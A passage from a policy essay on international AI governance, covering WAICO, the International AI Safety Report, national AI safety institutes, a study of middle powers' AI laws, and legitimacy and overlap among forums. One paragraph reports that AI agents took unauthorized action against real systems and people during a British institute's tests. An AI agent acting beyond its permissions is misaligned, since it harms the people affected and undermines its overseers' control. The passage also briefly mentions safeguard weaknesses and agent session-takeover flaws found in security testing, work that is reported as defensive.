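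According to the think tank CEIAS, WAICO also treats AI safety and governance largely as a matter of giving AI capabilities to states that lack them. Laos has good reason to want those capabilities, but more data centres there won't make a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco less likely to lose control of a model.

At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for affordable access to computing power. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported that some members liked the idea of the department, but it did not mention a decision. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) attributes two action plans from July to the Shanghai conference, although they are sometimes credited to WAICO.

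The organization is less than six months old, so it is too early to expect results, and its list of tasks reveals more than its record. A developer's home state can join, host and fund a safety body without intending it to restrain the state's own companies, so getting a superpower to join solves only part of the problem.

### Knowledge depends more on firms than on states

A body whose members mainly share knowledge should lose less when a government stays away. The best evidence is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. The United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026. The second edition lost little because it reviews published research, and American companies and universities kept publishing.

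The report, which governments commissioned in Britain, has even influenced state law in the United States while the federal government was losing interest. California's expert group on frontier AI cited the first edition repeatedly, and legislators drew on the group's work when they wrote SB-53, though they might well have passed a similar law anyway.

Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to unreleased models without any legal power to demand it. Companies agree partly because they receive free testing from skilled people, some of whom can draw on secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025 the institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded with fixes. The same year, its American counterpart, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that would have let an attacker take over the agent's session. OpenAI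 fixed them within one business day.

In July 2026 the British institute published an account of AI agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during its tests. It recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs (Schwab et al.). The publication is reassuring, because an institute that depends on companies' goodwill might be tempted to withhold such results.

Voluntary access has two weaknesses, though. A developer can refuse it, as the European Commission found when it asked Anthropic for access to Mythos. Britain's access also doesn't automatically extend to the rest of the network. Kenya's institute can learn from a British colleague how to run a test, but it can see confidential results only if the developer's agreement with Britain allows that. A knowledge-sharing body can therefore manage fairly well if a government stays out, but without the companies' cooperation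 it is limited to public information and models already on sale.

### What twenty middle powers have put into law

The members of an international body can also act at home, and until recently nobody had a clear picture of how much they had done. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Taiwan. None of them hosts a developer of frontier models by the study's definition. (France and Canada come closest, with Mistral and Cohere.)

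The researchers worked from official texts dated up to 30 July 2026 and looked for rules in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks
- testing models or checking claims about them
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and detecting violations
- reporting serious incidents

When a full search found nothing in an area, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence. Most databases of AI laws can't record this, so a reader can't tell whether a country has no rule or nobody looked for one. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

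Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding texts don't define the general-purpose models they affect. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires a developer to have its model evaluated. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas with non-binding documents that apply to AI in general. South Africa has no provisions, and all of those in Chile and Nigeria depend on bills that haven't passed.

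Provisions on risk assessment show the same weakness. Nearly half require a public authority, rather than a company, to assess the risk, and fewer than a quarter require anyone to send the result to a named authority. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require the companies providing these models to assess such risks.

These results show that some signatories of the Call for Control lacked domestic rules matching what they had endorsed. In September, Canada, Australia and Singapore asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, but at the end of July none of them required it of developers at home. Canada and the United Arab Emirates also endorsed sharing reports of serious incidents, but the researchers found no duty to report them in either country.

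This needn't be hypocrisy, since a government may want a common rule because it fears the consequences of acting alone. But Canada doesn't need Chinese or American consent to make its own hospitals and banks report AI incidents, and doing so would be better evidence of commitment than signing another agreement.

Schwab and colleagues wanted partly to provide evidence on Leicht's criticism of the middle-power strategy. As they summarize it, his criticism includes the advice that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI models. The findings fit his doubts about these states' power over developers. Most duties already fall on the companies and agencies that use AI, and prohibitions target uses nearly four times as often as capabilities.

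They support his advice much less. South Korea already has binding duties on developers. Bills in Kenya, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria would impose them too, but none has passed, so there is hardly any experience outside the EU and South Korea to show whether such duties work. The researchers conclude that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories. But they think these states can build the practical mechanisms a treaty would need, and can close gaps in their own laws before there is worldwide agreement on what to ban.

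People disagree about whether European rules spread beyond Europe. One side says a company can keep the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to Europeans, at little cost. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so customers elsewhere benefit too.

The study acknowledges several limits. It covers what rules require on paper, not whether anyone obeys them. Its 20 jurisdictions were chosen deliberately, so the percentages don't describe middle powers in general. Its categories draw partly on EU law, which helps explain why the EU scores best. These limits don't cast much doubt on the central finding that few binding duties apply to developers, because that finding doesn't depend on fine distinctions.

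### Who has a right to decide

A body that excludes the developers may achieve too little to deserve much authority, but if developers run it, most of the people exposed to the risk have no say. At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

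In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted which countries took part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, about three-fifths of the UN's members, took part in none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) draws on that body's report to describe a paradox in which there are many AI forums but few states take an active and continuous part in the important ones.

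WAICO has since brought in some of the countries left out of the seven initiatives, such as Laos and Togo. At least eight of its 38 signatories, including China, Brazil and Kenya, had already taken part in one of the initiatives, so it added at most 30 new countries. At least 88 countries are still outside both WAICO and the initiatives. Counting the New Delhi declaration would lower that number, though a country that signs a summit text may have had little part in writing it.

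Excluding countries from negotiations affects what the rules cover. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares European rules with the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. The African strategy treats environmental damage as a main category of risk, including electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. It also covers risks to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. A committee of American and European officials might have missed these risks. No African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Ghana and Cameroon became observers of the responsible committee only after it had finished the text.

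An agreement between the United States and China would have a larger gap in representation. The two countries have about 1.75 billion people, or 21% of the world's population, so nearly four out of five people would live under a deal that their governments had no part in. A body run by developers would represent even fewer people.

A long list of member states doesn't guarantee that their people have a voice. Myanmar belongs to WAICO, but its military rulers hardly speak for its population. Dominica's signature counts the same as Indonesia's, although Indonesia has roughly 4,000 times as many people. People whom a rule would burden also have a claim to be heard. Kenya has every right to decide which models its hospitals may use, but it has a weaker claim to decide alone whether a company in California may train one. When the training itself endangers Kenyans, Kenya and the United States both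 have a claim, and no existing body gives both of them a say over it.

Companies can attend international AI forums without making the decisions. Natorski finds that governments kept control of the agenda, negotiations and implementation in the forums he studied, even where companies and civil society took part.

### What makes people accept an international body

For *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg described international organizations to people in four countries, varying what they said about how each one made decisions and what it achieved. People had more confidence in organizations that were open and fair, and in those that solved problems. So an AI body can't rely on a wide membership to make up for achieving nothing, or on good results to make up for a closed decision process.

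In a second set of experiments, published in 2021, Dellmuth and Tallberg tested how political leaders' statements affect people's confidence in international organizations. Criticism lowered confidence more than praise raised it, and national governments and civil society groups had more influence than the organizations themselves. If an American president attacks an AI body, the body's own replies to the American public therefore probably won't repair the damage.

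Neither study was about AI, and both measured opinions rather than compliance. A company may comply with a body it considers illegitimate if the fine is large enough. Public acceptance matters more for a body that cannot impose fines and depends on continued government support.

### Rivals or a division of labour

AI forums are now so numerous that they could interfere with one another. Brookings's *A summer of AI summits* presented the 2026 summits as evidence of a widening divide between the United States and China. On 2 September, less than seven weeks after the WAICO signing, G20 innovation ministers issued a joint statement on new technologies. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented this as the start of an American answer to WAICO.

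Yet China joined that G20 statement. Its ambassador in Washington later invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China gave up nothing by making the offer, and the United States was unlikely to accept, but the two governments clearly don't treat every forum as a choice between camps.

Some smaller countries take part in more than one body, which suggests that the bodies aren't crowding each other out. Kenya belongs to both the institutes' network and WAICO, and Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and WAICO's founding agreement. The State Department's draft letter to Pax Silica members suggests that countries face more pressure to choose when chips are at stake. WAICO and Pax Silica compete for countries' loyalty more than they duplicate each other's work, since WAICO offers training and technology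 while Pax Silica protects supply chains.

The division of work among these bodies is mostly sensible. The institutes develop tests, the UN panel reviews the science, the convention protects human rights and WAICO helps countries that lack the technology. But nobody planned it, and it leaves out the most important jobs. None of these bodies can investigate an accident at a frontier developer or check whether a company has stopped a dangerous training run. Adding more forums of the same kind won't fill that gap. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have several places to meet but would still lack a body with inspectors.

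The number of meetings is also a burden. In July 2026, the Global Dialogue met in Geneva, the institutes' network in Seoul and WAICO's founders in Shanghai. The United States can send a different team to each, but a ministry with three AI specialists has to skip some meetings or send people who haven't had time to read the papers.

WAICO and the institutes' network are most likely to conflict over technical standards, because both want to influence how countries assess AI. WAICO doesn't appear to have adopted a standard yet. When it does, Kenya will be a good place to see whether the two bodies' approaches are compatible. If Kenyan regulators can use one test report for both, the bodies will have divided the work. If they need separate reports, developers will pay for the same test twice, and a small regulator may accept whichever report is easier to get.
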